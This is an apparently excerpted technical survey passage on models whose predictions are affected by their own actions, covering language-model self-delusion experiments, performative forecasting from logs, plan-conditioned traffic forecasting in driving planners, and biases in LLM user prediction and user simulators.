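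Records of conversations have the same ambiguity. Counsellors say "you sound angry" when they notice anger, but the remark may also annoy people, and either could explain the angry replies that follow it. If the remark does annoy people, a chatbot that makes it has good reason to expect anger. A chatbot that ignored its own remarks altogether would avoid self-delusion but fail to predict the annoyance it caused.

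### A language model's own words

In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's words are actions. Suppose a user writes x₁, the model answers x₂, and the user writes x₃. Let θ be the user's mood, which a human counsellor could have sensed but the model cannot observe. The correct belief about it is

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂).

The model's answer x₂ still appears in the last term because the user was reacting to it. The formula leaves out P(x₂ | θ, x₁), the chance that a counsellor who sensed the mood would have given that answer.

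A model still has to treat the user's words as evidence. *A Tale of Two Structures* (2025) has a toy example in which 75% of conversations are about the weather and the rest are fairy tales. The opening "It is a sunny day" is more common in fairy tales, so a conversation that starts with it has only a 50% chance of being about the weather. A model that treated the user's opening as an intervention would still estimate a 75% chance.

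Ordinary training on text does not distinguish between the two speakers. Ortega and colleagues propose a method that does, called counterfactual teaching. The model acts, and an expert who can see the hidden factor then reveals what they would have done at that point. The model learns to predict the expert's answer, but the game continues from the model's own action. They prove that a flexible enough model trained this way ends up treating its past actions as interventions.

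The method needs an expert to be available throughout training. Recorded demonstrations cannot replace the expert, because once the model chooses differently from the person in the recording, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Switching to a recording of someone who made the model's choice does not help, since that person may have been responding to a different hidden factor. This problem remains even if the recordings contain every possible sequence of events.

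In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on records of experts playing a padlock game with 15 switches. The correct positions of the first ten switches were the same in every game, and those of the last five were random. The experts knew the whole code, so the lock always opened once they had set the last switches. The network learned to expect the lock to open after its own moves too, although it had no way to predict the last five positions.

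Douglas and colleagues measured the gap between the network's predicted chance of opening the lock and the true chance, on a scale where zero means the two match. Further training on the network's own games cut the gap from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, so it had learned how often its guesses failed without getting much better at guessing. The experts' records were still useful, because a network trained only on random play succeeded in just 0.05% of games.

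Douglas and colleagues also describe a model that mistakes its own action for evidence about who is acting. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a first heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that imitates the winners also starts with a heart two thirds of the time, although it would always win after a first diamond, because every winner who started that way played two more diamonds.

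The model in effect predicts that a random player will finish its game. Retraining it on its own winning games raises the share of first diamonds from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining converges to optimal play. A tutoring system could make the same mistake about a student. If most tutors in its records explained hard problems badly, it might predict that the student would give up on one, even if its own explanation would have kept the student going.

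### Learning a forecast's effect from logs

If people's hidden reasons cause the trouble, an operator might prefer logs of a machine whose every input is on record. Nothing hidden affects the machine's choices, but another obstacle appears. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang asked when such logs are enough to work out how a forecast affects the person it is about. They wanted the average outcome for someone with features x if the system gave them the forecast ŷ:

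M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)].

Most deployed forecasters are deterministic, meaning they always give the same forecast for the same features. The logs therefore contain only one forecast for each kind of person, and nobody can see what effect a different forecast would have had.

Suppose the tariff company now sends each customer a personal forecast based on their past usage x, which ranges from 0 to 1. The company forecasts an acceptance chance of 0.5x, and customers in the logs do accept at a rate of 0.5x. At least three explanations fit these logs perfectly.

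| Account | Chance of accepting | x = 0.8, forecast 40% | x = 0.8, forecast 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts have no influence | 0.5x | 40% | 40% |
| Forecasts have some influence | 0.4x + 0.2ŷ | 40% | 50% |
| Customers simply follow the forecast | ŷ | 40% | 90% |

The company has only told customers with x = 0.8 that their chance is 40%, and the accounts give the same result for that forecast, so data from more customers would not help tell the accounts apart. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no one can identify a deterministic forecaster's effect from its logs. They then give three conditions under which the effect can be identified from logs.

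**Randomised predictions.** If the company adds random noise to its forecasts, customers with the same usage get different forecasts, and any difference in how often they accept is due to the forecast. Some systems already add such noise to protect privacy. The logs support conclusions only about forecasts that the old system could have given to the same kind of person. If the noise shifts a 40% forecast by at most 5 points, the company can't learn the effect of a 90% forecast unless it assumes the effect is linear. Randomising forecasts would be harder for a bank, because it would mean setting interest rates at random, which regulation prevents.

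A deployed model is **overparameterised** here if its forecast depends on the features in a more complicated way than the outcome directly does. Suppose the company forecasts 0.3x + 0.2x² and knows that the direct effect of usage on acceptance is linear. If the middle account is true, customers accept at a rate of 0.46x + 0.04x². The x² term can only have come through the forecast, so the forecast's influence is 0.04/0.2 = 0.2. This result depends entirely on the assumption of linearity. The logs could look exactly the same if usage itself had a slightly curved effect and the forecast had none.

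This second condition also fails when retraining has fully succeeded. If the outcome is a direct part plus a fixed multiple of the forecast, a forecast that always comes true is the direct part scaled up, as 0.5x is of 0.4x in the middle account. Because the forecast is proportional to the direct part, an analyst cannot separate their effects using the logs.

**Discrete outputs.** Suppose the company labels customers only as "likely" or "unlikely" to accept, with a cut-off at some level of usage. Customers just above and just below the cut-off are almost identical but get different labels. If acceptance jumps from 44% to 52% at the cut-off, the label raises acceptance by 8 percentage points, provided that nothing else changes abruptly there. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It estimates the effect only near the cut-off. To apply that estimate to everyone, the company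 has to assume that the label has the same effect at every level of usage.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues checked these results on US census data to which they had added a simulated influence of forecasts. When the logs came from a deterministic linear forecaster, a model that took the forecast as an input learned the equivalent of the table's last account, which attributed the outcome entirely to the forecast. After a new forecaster replaced the old one, this model predicted worse than a model that ignored forecasts. Under each of the three conditions, the model that included the forecast no longer had this disadvantage, and even a little noise was enough to remove it. The simulation followed the same assumptions as the proofs, so it does not test whether real people react in this way.

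All three conditions require logs that include the forecasts, and few public datasets have these. The proofs also assume that a forecast affects only the person it is about, so they would not cover customers who told their neighbours what the company had predicted.

The effects of a chatbot's replies may be easier to learn than the effects of a bank's decisions, because most chatbots choose their replies partly at random. Given the full conversation up to that point, the random part of the choice is unrelated to the user's hidden mood. An analyst could therefore use logs of the conversation and the reply to estimate the effect of any reply that the chatbot had a reasonable chance of giving. In practice the same conversation almost never occurs twice, so the analyst would have to group similar conversations and replies, which again requires assumptions about which differences matter.

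### Tests on language models

The theory proves that a model can predict its training records perfectly and still wrongly predict the results of its own actions, but it does not show how often trained systems do so. Developers usually train assistants further on their own outputs, and Douglas and colleagues argue that this should reduce self-delusion. They left tests on full-scale language models to later work.

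The closest test so far concerns factual questions. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or hiding it, and in some cases adding advice that supposedly came from another model. Showing the first answer raised the model's confidence by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. It should have had no effect, because the answer contained no information beyond what the model already had. The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was shown and in 32.5% when it was hidden. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview also changed their answers less often when the first answer was shown.

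This looks like self-delusion, but a further result makes that explanation less certain. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size, the effect vanished. Gemma changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when the other answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Gemma therefore gave no weight to another model's answer, which is real evidence, although it had given weight to its own uninformative one. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to a drive for self-consistency. It would also fit a model that had learned from human text that speakers seldom contradict themselves.

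The other experiment used invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. Nothing relevant was hidden, so conditioning and intervening should have given the same result, yet the model still changed its answer about half as often when it could see that answer (17.2% against 33.2%). A hidden factor cannot fully explain this difference, although the model got only 76% of these questions right and so was not making full use of the list.

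Gambling tasks come closer to the slot-machine example. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that the small model Gemma2 2B became more confident in an action the more often it appeared in the context, even if it paid badly, as the theory predicts for a model that takes its own pulls as evidence. The larger Gemma2 27B did not show this bias, but it stuck too early with whatever had paid best so far. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek chose repeatedly between two equally good arms. They almost always started with the arm labelled X, and early wins led them to persist with it. Those wins were real evidence, so this persistence need not be a delusion.

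Models also react strongly to statements inserted into their own reasoning. In a test described in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers stopped a model partway through its reasoning and added a sentence stating that a second look at the grid showed another move to be correct, although no second look had taken place. The model switched to that move in every case where its confidence in its original choice had been below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95%. However, the added sentence reported an observation as well as naming a move, so the test does not show that naming the move alone would have had the same effect.

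Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, planted errors in a model's record of its own earlier answers. The task was to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. The more errors the record contained, the more errors the model made at turn 100, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. This is closer to the card game, because the model continues as the error-prone speaker implied by its record. It is not a test of inference about a hidden fact, since the prompt contained everything the models needed. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 that reason at length before answering did not have the problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on task success had weakened the tendency to continue the text, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns had reduced the influence of those turns.

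None of these experiments reproduces the prize-or-frog game. To test for the error directly, researchers could show a language model the records of informed players, let it choose a box without the information those players had, and ask for the chance of a prize before the box opens. They would then repeat the question, attributing the same choice once to an informed player and once to a coin toss. A model without the error would answer 50% for its own choice and for the coin toss, and close to 100% for the informed player.

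## Tests on recorded and simulated traffic

Driving software usually detects the road users around the car, forecasts where each will go, plans a path that avoids the forecast positions, and then steers along that path. Engineers call this predict-then-plan. The forecast is a marginal prediction, meaning that it does not depend on the plan, because it is made first. *INTERACT* points out that more accurate forecasting does not solve the problem, because the forecast still would not depend on the plan.

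The usual remedy is to give the forecaster a candidate plan and have it predict how others would move if the car followed that plan. Roboticists call the result an ego-conditioned forecast, where "ego" means the car under control. The term covers both conditional predictions, which treat the plan as evidence, and interventional predictions, which treat it as an intervention.

Early work trained such models on recordings. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) used 19 million scenes recorded by Waymo. The model usually received the path one vehicle later took, and forecast the other vehicles' movements for the next 15 seconds. Including that path cut the average distance error by 10%. On a measure that counts only the best of six forecasts, the error fell by 3%, and on the public Argoverse dataset it fell by 0.8%. Tolstaya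 and colleagues also describe a case in which two cars in parallel lanes slowed for the same traffic light, and the model could not detect that neither car was reacting to the other.

*M2I* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2022) labels one road user in each pair the influencer and the other, which reaches their closest point later, the reactor. Its model missed the reactor's path in 12% of cases when given the influencer's true future path, and in 23% without it. The true path is not known on the road, and with a forecast in its place the model missed 25%. A driverless car that treats itself as the influencer can use its own planned path instead of a forecast, but that may be a path no human driver in its position would have followed.

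### Reactions to moves the car has not made

Tang and colleagues showed what can go wrong in that case with their simulated crossing, described earlier, where the conditional forecast that the human driver would always yield was false. The simulated cars follow a noisy version of the intelligent driver model (IDM), a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. The car that would reach the crossing sooner at its current speed has the right of way, and the other treats the crossing as a place to stop.

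At their starting speeds, the human car would reach the crossing in 1.9 seconds and the robot in 3. The robot then accelerates at 5 metres per second squared until it reaches 10 metres per second, which gets it to the crossing in 1.75 seconds. Ignoring noise, the human car keeps the right of way for most of the first second, so its driver has no reason to brake until the two cars are close.

Tang and colleagues computed the conditional forecast by weighting simulated runs according to how well they matched the robot's whole trajectory. They then forced the robot to follow that trajectory and simulated the human's response. They used 10,000 trials for the comparison.

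Tang and colleagues looked for a sign of the error in recordings of real traffic. A driver cannot react in the first second to what another car will do in the fifth, so an interventional forecast of the other drivers' early positions does not depend on the later part of the car's plan. A conditional forecast can, because the later part of the plan is evidence of what the other drivers did earlier.

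To measure this dependence, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. They split a six-second plan into three segments of two seconds each and measured how accurately the model forecast the first two seconds when it had different combinations of segments. For segments it did not have, they substituted samples from a model that forecast the robot's path without seeing the plan. If v is the accuracy with a given set of segments, the Shapley value of segment 2 is

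φ₂ = ⅓[v(2) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(1,2) − v(1)] + ⅙[v(2,3) − v(3)] + ⅓[v(1,2,3) − v(1,3)].

This is the average improvement from adding segment 2. For an interventional forecaster, segments 2 and 3 should both have a value of about zero.

Tang and colleagues applied the test to Trajectron++, then a leading forecaster, on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded driving. Trajectron++ processes the plan step by step, as another driver would experience it, but it also compresses the whole plan into a summary that affects the forecast from the first moment. The team tested the model with and without this summary. The table gives each segment's average contribution, in metres, to forecasting where a vehicle would be after two seconds.

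| Segment of the robot's plan | Original model | Summary removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 seconds | 0.0332 | 0.0156 |
| 2–4 seconds | 0.0117 | 0.0000 |
| 4–6 seconds | 0.0109 | 0.0000 |

Shapley values add up to the total improvement, so about 40% of the original model's gain came from moves the robot had not yet made. The amounts are small, about a centimetre for each later segment, and vary widely between scenes. Tang and colleagues expect the bias to matter in the small share of traffic where vehicles interact closely. They could not measure its consequences without letting a car act on the forecasts.

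### Why accuracy on recordings favours the riskier model

In the merging example, the unsafe 95% forecast scored better than the correct 70% forecast on the recorded merges. The same would happen under any proper scoring rule, and more recordings would not narrow the gap, because human drivers' actions carry information about the drivers around them. The car's own plan carries no such information, so the model that scores better is riskier to plan with.

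The nuScenes results show this effect on one measure, logarithmic loss. Giving Trajectron++ the robot's plan reduced this loss by 13.4% with the faulty summary and by 4.8% without it, so a developer who looked only at that score would keep the fault. The two versions had almost equal distance errors, and the corrected version forecast final positions slightly better. The rule that the conditional model always scores better therefore applies to ideal models under a proper scoring rule, but trained models can depart from it on particular measures.

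Tang and colleagues propose that a benchmark should compare only models for which later segments have Shapley values near zero. This would exclude models that react to future moves, but it would not remove every hidden cause. In the merging example, even the first movement of a merge is evidence of an obliging driver, so a model could pass the test and still forecast 95%.

### Three ways to plan with forecasts that depend on the plan

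Forecasts that depend on the plan create a circular problem, because the planner needs a forecast to choose the plan. *CARE* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a robot that carries loads for a person, adds that if a safety filter changes the chosen action, the forecast has to be for the changed action.

Three recent planners deal with this problem in different ways. Their developers tested all three in nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator built from recorded driving. Its main score runs from 0 to 100 and combines safety, progress and comfort. In the usual reactive setting, IDM controls the other cars. One nuPlan benchmark, Val14, has 1,118 mostly routine scenes. Another, interPlan, has 80 harder, handmade scenes, and researchers often report results separately for 30 lane changes in light, medium or dense traffic.

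**Mutual adjustment.** *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner called BIBeR that adjusts the plan and the forecasts to each other. It starts with 128 candidate paths for the car and five marginal forecasts for each nearby vehicle. It takes each vehicle in turn, beginning with the car itself, and gives more weight to the paths that do well given the current weights on the other vehicles' paths. Ten rounds of this approximate a Nash equilibrium, in which no driver could do better by changing only their own path. As with the fixed points discussed earlier, the plan is then a good response to a forecast that already accounts for the plan.

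BIBeR also compares its adjusted and original forecasts with each driver's actual movements. If the adjusted forecasts match less well, it adjusts less, so the car becomes more cautious around a driver who does not react as expected. This check improved the safety margin in simulated lane changes.

In the 30 lane changes, a version of BIBeR scored 84.53, compared with 67.88 for DTPP, an earlier planner that also gives its forecaster the car's plan. On the full set of interPlan scenes, BIBeR's score fell from 55.59 to 49.37 when it started from a joint forecast, which predicts all vehicles together, including the car itself. Distelzweig and colleagues explain that a joint forecast already fixes how the interaction will go, perhaps in a way that does not suit the car. The two forecasters may also have differed in quality.

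*INTERACT* assumes that other drivers react to what the car appears to be doing and hardly notice small differences in how it does it. The planner picks five distinct manoeuvres and makes one forecast for each. It then improves each manoeuvre through small changes, penalising those that move it far from the version used for the forecast. It scored 89.07 on the 30 lane changes, compared with 84.53 for BIBeR. On Test14-hard, a set of difficult recorded scenes, it scored 85.28, compared with 83.00 for BIBeR.

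Without the penalty, the plan could drift away from the path on which the forecast was based. The car made more progress on the hard scenes, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6.3 points. The planner had found paths that looked safe only because the forecast reactions were to a different path.

*INTERACT* uses an existing forecaster, SMART, which predicts every vehicle's movement in half-second steps. At each step, the planner replaces SMART's forecast for its own car with the planned move. *INTERACT* calls this exact conditioning, but in Tang and colleagues' terms it is an intervention on the model, because later moves cannot affect earlier forecasts. Hidden causes remain a problem because SMART may still predict other vehicles' movements as if a human driver from its training data had made the planned merge.

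In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) generate many random variations on the car's current plan and group the similar ones. They use SMART to predict several possible reactions to a typical plan from each group, then combine the plans, giving most weight to those with the lowest expected penalty. The car carries out the first step of the combined plan and repeats the process. Plans that quickly reveal whether another driver will yield tend to have a lower estimated risk, so the car may edge forward to find out.

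Mustafa and colleagues compared this method with four simpler planners that used the same forecaster. The other drivers ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. The table shows the results of 20 runs per planner in which the car joined traffic from a slip road.

| Planner | Runs with a collision | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0 | 8.3 s |
| Forecast ignores the plan | 2 | 11.5 s |
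| Forecast uses only the previous plan | 5 | 7.8 s |
| Forecast keeps only the likeliest reaction | 4 | 7.5 s |
| Chances of each reaction stay fixed over the forecast | 3 | 9.1 s |

All three simpler planners that took the plan into account crashed more often than the one that ignored it. Mustafa and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence that the approaching driver would yield, the danger Tang and colleagues had warned of. The full method used the same forecaster without crashing, so how a planner handles uncertainty about reactions may matter as much as whether it forecasts them. But these differences are weak evidence with only 20 runs, since zero crashes in 20 runs is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 14%.

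For merges into an adjacent lane, Mustafa and colleagues report success rates of 75% for the full method and 37.5% for predict-then-plan. The 37.5% rate cannot come from 20 runs, because that would mean 7.5 successful merges. All five reported rates are consistent with 16 runs.

### Whether plans depend on forecasts

Some driving models produce actions directly, without a separate forecasting stage, so it is unclear whether they forecast other cars. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the internal states of three models. The first imitates recorded drivers, the second learned by trial and error in simulation, and the third was SMART. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from each model's internal state where a nearby vehicle and the model's own car would be up to four seconds later.

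Jeon and colleagues then altered the internal state. In some cases they moved the forecast position of another vehicle into the car's path, and in others they corrected a wrong forecast. The plan that the probe read out changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error model and 40 of 64 for SMART. Correcting a forecast often brought the plan back to a safer path. They conclude that forecasts of other vehicles causally affect the plan.

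However, the forecasts often came too late. In the imitation model, the signal for the vehicle that the car was about to hit became strong only in the last second before the collision. The trial-and-error model showed a similar pattern, though the evidence came from far fewer crashes. The models left the road more often when all the other vehicles were removed, even though this should have made driving easier. They seem to have relied partly on the mere presence of traffic.

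These experiments test whether the plan depends on the forecast. To test whether a model forgets its own influence, researchers would have to alter the internal plan and check whether the forecast of the other vehicle changed. The study also used a probe to read the plans, so it does not show that a car would have driven differently.

A more accurate forecast does not always lead to a better plan. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2025) gave existing planners the actual future movements of nearby vehicles. In reactive simulation, these were the simulated vehicles' actual responses to the plan under consideration, which amounts to a perfect interventional prediction. The planners did not drive better overall. In one scene, the planner DTPP avoided a pedestrian when using its own inaccurate forecasts but hit the pedestrian when given perfect ones. This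 may be because a planner trained alongside a flawed forecaster learns to compensate for the flaws, so a better forecast can make its plans worse.

### Planners that ignore reactions and replan

Distelzweig led the work on BIBeR and *INTERACT* and also the study of perfect forecasts, which supports a serious case against forecasting reactions at all. A car that can observe how others react may not need to predict their reactions. In nuPlan the car makes a new plan ten times a second. If another driver travelling at 15 metres per second brakes at 3 metres per second squared, a forecast that the driver will keep a constant speed is wrong by 24 metres after four seconds, but by only 1.5 centimetres after a tenth of a second, when the car makes its next plan. In *Driving is a Game*, constant-speed forecasts this short were more accurate than those of BIBeR's learned forecaster in every kind of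 simulated traffic tested.

PDM-Closed, a simple planner built on this approach, tries several speeds along its lane, assumes everyone else will keep a constant velocity, and picks the best option. According to *CaRL* (2025), it scores over 92 on Val14, whether the other cars react to it or follow recorded paths. *CaRL*'s own planner, which learned by trial and error, scored 90.6 with reactive cars and 91.3 with recorded ones. PDM-Closed has an advantage because it picks its path with a formula very close to the benchmark's scoring rule. Still, a planner that ignores reactions can do very well on ordinary driving.

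The lane-change results strengthen the evidence that ignoring other drivers' reactions makes a planner worse. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, so its low score on these tests does not show how much ignoring reactions hurts it. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* introduced SPDM, which adds paths into other lanes but keeps the constant-velocity forecasts. BIBeR uses SPDM's candidate paths and adds forecasts of reactions. Comparing the three planners separates the benefit of better candidate paths from the benefit of forecasting reactions. The table gives their scores on the 30 lane changes, with other cars controlled by either IDM or SMART, a model trained on recorded traffic.

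| Planner | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (stays in lane) | 61.55 | 54.06 |
| SPDM (can change lanes) | 84.07 | 63.40 |
| BIBeR (also forecasts reactions) | 84.53 | 70.03 |

In IDM traffic, adding lane changes raised the score by 22.5 points, and forecasting reactions added another half a point. BIBeR achieved that half-point gain only when it first filtered its paths with constant-velocity forecasts. Without the filter, it scored 81.17, below SPDM. In learned traffic, lane changes added 9.3 points and forecasting reactions added 6.6. On routine scenes in learned traffic, forecasting reactions lowered the Val14 score slightly, from 88.53 for SPDM to 87.36 for BIBeR.

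*INTERACT* provides a cleaner comparison because it changed only the forecasts and kept the rest of the planner the same. On Test14-hard, the planner did just as well with forecasts that ignored its plan as with forecasts that depended on it, scoring 0.14 points higher. On the 30 lane changes, it scored 4.36 points lower with forecasts that ignored the plan. The collision and safety-margin scores did not change, and the main difference was that the car made less progress. Such overly cautious driving is expected from a planner with marginal predictions, although with only 30 scenes, the difference is equivalent to losing the full score on just over one scene.

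TerraZero has the highest Val14 score in *INTERACT*'s comparison, 94.19, even though it makes no explicit forecasts. This does not show that reactions are unimportant, because TerraZero learned through self-play, driving among copies of itself. Its training therefore included the consequences of its own moves, and it could learn to allow for them without forecasting them separately.

Frequent replanning works best when the car is already doing something that others can react to. The stationary car in the merging example could replan ten times a second and decide to wait each time, because nobody would react to a car that was not moving. A planner with a rule for edging forward could avoid this problem without predicting any reaction.

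Simple forecasts also take less computing time. According to its published timings, *INTERACT* needs roughly 0.24 seconds to produce a plan, even with all five manoeuvres processed in parallel, so a real car could replan about four times a second. Faster hardware or a smaller forecaster would narrow the gap.

### Whether simulated drivers react like people

These results depend heavily on how the simulated drivers behave. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes nuPlan, IDM cars follow the centre of their lane and adjust their speed to what is ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists do not react, because their behaviour is hard to model. An IDM driver cannot detect a car edging over from the next lane, so it does not slow down to let that car in. Once the car is directly ahead, the IDM driver brakes by formula and is never irritated or inattentive. Tests in such traffic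 can therefore understate the value of influencing drivers early and overstate how reliably real drivers will give way later.

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM drivers closest to the tested car with a model trained on recorded traffic, which brought the safety margins between vehicles much closer to those in the recordings. On Test14-hard, the score of PDM-Closed, a simple rule-based planner, fell from 75.19 to 67.33, while the score of the paths that the human drivers had taken rose from 68.80 to 85.85. The learned traffic thus reversed the ranking from IDM traffic, where PDM-Closed had outscored the human drivers even though Test14-hard consists of scenes on which it does badly.

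The reversal and BIBeR's larger gain in learned traffic both suggest that IDM traffic is too unrealistic to settle whether forecasting reactions helps. But learned traffic favors the recorded human path over a new plan, because learned drivers tend to behave as the recorded drivers did, and those drivers were responding to that path.

Learned drivers can also hide the error that Tang and colleagues warned about. Suppose a developer trained a simulated driver on the 1,000 records in the merging example, which do not show whether a driver was obliging. The simulated driver would yield to 95% of merges, because drivers yielded in 95% of the recorded ones. A car that relied on the conditional prediction would then seem right in a closed-loop test, although only 70% of real drivers would yield. More simulated runs would not reveal the error, because the forecaster and the simulator would share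 it.

Mustafa and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests because they set how cooperative each simulated driver was instead of learning it from recordings. Overconfident planners did crash in those tests, but the researchers chose how many drivers would refuse to yield, so the crash rates cannot show how often the same planners would crash among real drivers.

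## Tests of language models that predict users

A language model can predict a user by estimating the probability of a particular decision or by writing the user's next message. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly by comparing predictions with records of people talking to chatbots. Traffic records can mislead because drivers react to cues that nobody recorded. Chatbot records have less of this problem because the chatbot usually had no information about the user beyond the conversation. The tests can therefore focus on whether predictions differ between chatbots as much as people's behaviour does.

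### Forecasts of decisions in a repeated game

In the repeated game described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that forecasts barely changed with the agent's personality. The 42 users, from a Chinese university, each played six rounds with each of five agents, for a total of 1,260 rounds. Each agent's prompt called for extreme openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism. In each round, the user and the agent could talk before each chose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation earned two points each, and mutual defection earned nothing. A player who defected against a cooperator earned three points and left the other with none. Defecting never lowered a player's score in the current round, so the main reason to cooperate was that it might affect how the other player behaved later. Users cooperated in 82.4% of first rounds and 42.4% of last rounds.

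The eight forecasting models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. They forecast the decisions in each user's second to fifth games. In the fullest version of the test, the prompt contained both players' earlier decisions and all the dialogue up to that point. Even so, the average forecasts for the agreeable and extraverted agents differed by only 1.4 points, while users' cooperation differed by 16.1 points. The test left out the first game, in which some users had met one of these agents. Over all five games, in which every user met every agent, cooperation differed by 16.3 points.

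Two common summary scores did not reveal the problem. The average error was −0.1 points overall because errors for different agents, such as −6.0 for the agreeable agent and +8.6 for the extraverted one, offset each other. The other score, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen round of cooperation has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen round of defection. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.82 for each agent. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so raising all of a model's forecasts for the extraverted agent by ten points would not change its AUC for that agent.

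Gains and losses in accuracy also offset each other when users announced what they would do. Almost all these announcements promised cooperation, and users broke more than a quarter of the promises. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models the current round's dialogue as well as the record of the current game, accuracy on rounds with an announcement barely changed, from 73% to 74%. It rose from 76% to 95% where users kept their word and fell from 65% to 17% where they broke it. The models took the announcements too literally, although a promise is partly an attempt to get the agent to cooperate.

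When users in that game announced a choice they had not yet made, the models predicted a 69% chance that they would keep their word. Adding a short record of what each user had said and then done lowered the forecast to 40%, the true rate. Adding personality scores helped much less. Users cooperated more with agents whose defining trait they shared, and the forecasts largely missed this even with the users' scores in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a predictor makes best use of information that directly states the relation it has to predict. They recommend that a platform with several agent personas calibrate its forecasts separately for each.

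The study has limits beyond the fact that the forecasting models were not playing the game themselves. Zhang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning and tested none larger than 36 billion parameters, so frontier models might do better. The agreeable and extraverted agents were also the most different of ten possible pairs, and picking the largest of several measured gaps tends to overstate its true size.

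The agents differed in their decisions as well as their personalities, so users may have responded to both. The agreeable agent cooperated in 89.3% of rounds, the extraverted one in 72.2%, and the neurotic one in 67.5%. Decisions alone do not explain how often users cooperated, because they cooperated more often with the neurotic agent than with the extraverted one.

### How alignment training affects forecasts

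Developers had trained all eight forecasting models to follow instructions, and such training may make forecasts less sensitive to the other player's behavior. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of open-weight models. Each pair had a base model, trained only to continue text, and an aligned version, trained further to give responses people approve of. Both models predicted 10,050 decisions by people who had bargained, negotiated, traded or played repeated games against language models.

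The base model's forecasts correlated better with people's decisions in 213 of 235 comparisons. This advantage appeared only after the players had already played a round together. In the first round of bargaining, the aligned model predicted better in 61 comparisons and the base model in 32. From the second round on, the base model predicted better in 82 and the aligned model in 4. Negotiation and persuasion games showed the same reversal. Aligned models also predicted better in 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games, and did better on choices between lotteries, where there is no other player.

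Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment training shifts a model's predictions towards how people should behave. In a one-off game, people come fairly close to behaving that way. In a longer game they retaliate, return favours and bluff, and their choices depend on how the other player has treated them. An aligned model seems to predict this dependence less well, which would fit the flat forecasts Zhang and colleagues found.

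The link is plausible but untested. A correlation, like AUC, does not change if every forecast is too high by the same amount. Shapira and colleagues also did not check whether the forecasts changed by the right amount from one opponent to another. Running the base versions of Zhang and colleagues' eight models on the same 1,008 rounds would test the link more directly.

### Simulated users that inherit an old assistant's behaviour

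A *user simulator* is a model that plays a human user so that developers can test or train an assistant without real people. It writes each user message in response to the conversation so far, including the assistant's messages, but it can still fail to account for the assistant's influence on the user. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) trace this fault to a common way of training simulators.

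Developers often want to test an assistant on a particular kind of user, such as a frustrated traveller. They start with logs of an earlier assistant and have a language model label each complete conversation, for example as "ends up frustrated". They then train a simulator to write the user's messages given the label. To test a new assistant, they give the simulator the same label. However, the users in the logs may have ended up frustrated because the old assistant was unhelpful. The simulator has learned to write angry messages when given that label, so it may write them even when the new assistant's answers are perfect. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this *look-ahead bias*, because the label brings information from the end of a conversation into its earlier turns.

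In a numerical example, a shopper makes a vague request and the assistant recommends one of two items. When the assistant recommends the better item, shoppers buy it 80% of the time. When it recommends the worse item, they buy it 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each item equally often, so 50% of the logged conversations ended in a purchase. The developers label each conversation by whether the shopper bought anything. In this simple case, a simulator trained on the labels learns that shoppers labeled "buys" always buy and the others never do, whatever the assistant recommends.

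If a new assistant always recommended the better item, it would succeed with 80% of real shoppers but only 50% of simulated ones, because only half of the simulated shoppers have the label "buys". An assistant that always recommended the worse item would also succeed with 50% of simulated shoppers, although it would succeed with only 20% of real ones. The simulator treats a reaction to the old assistant as a fixed trait of the shopper, so its 50% is a marginal prediction even though it receives every recommendation as input.

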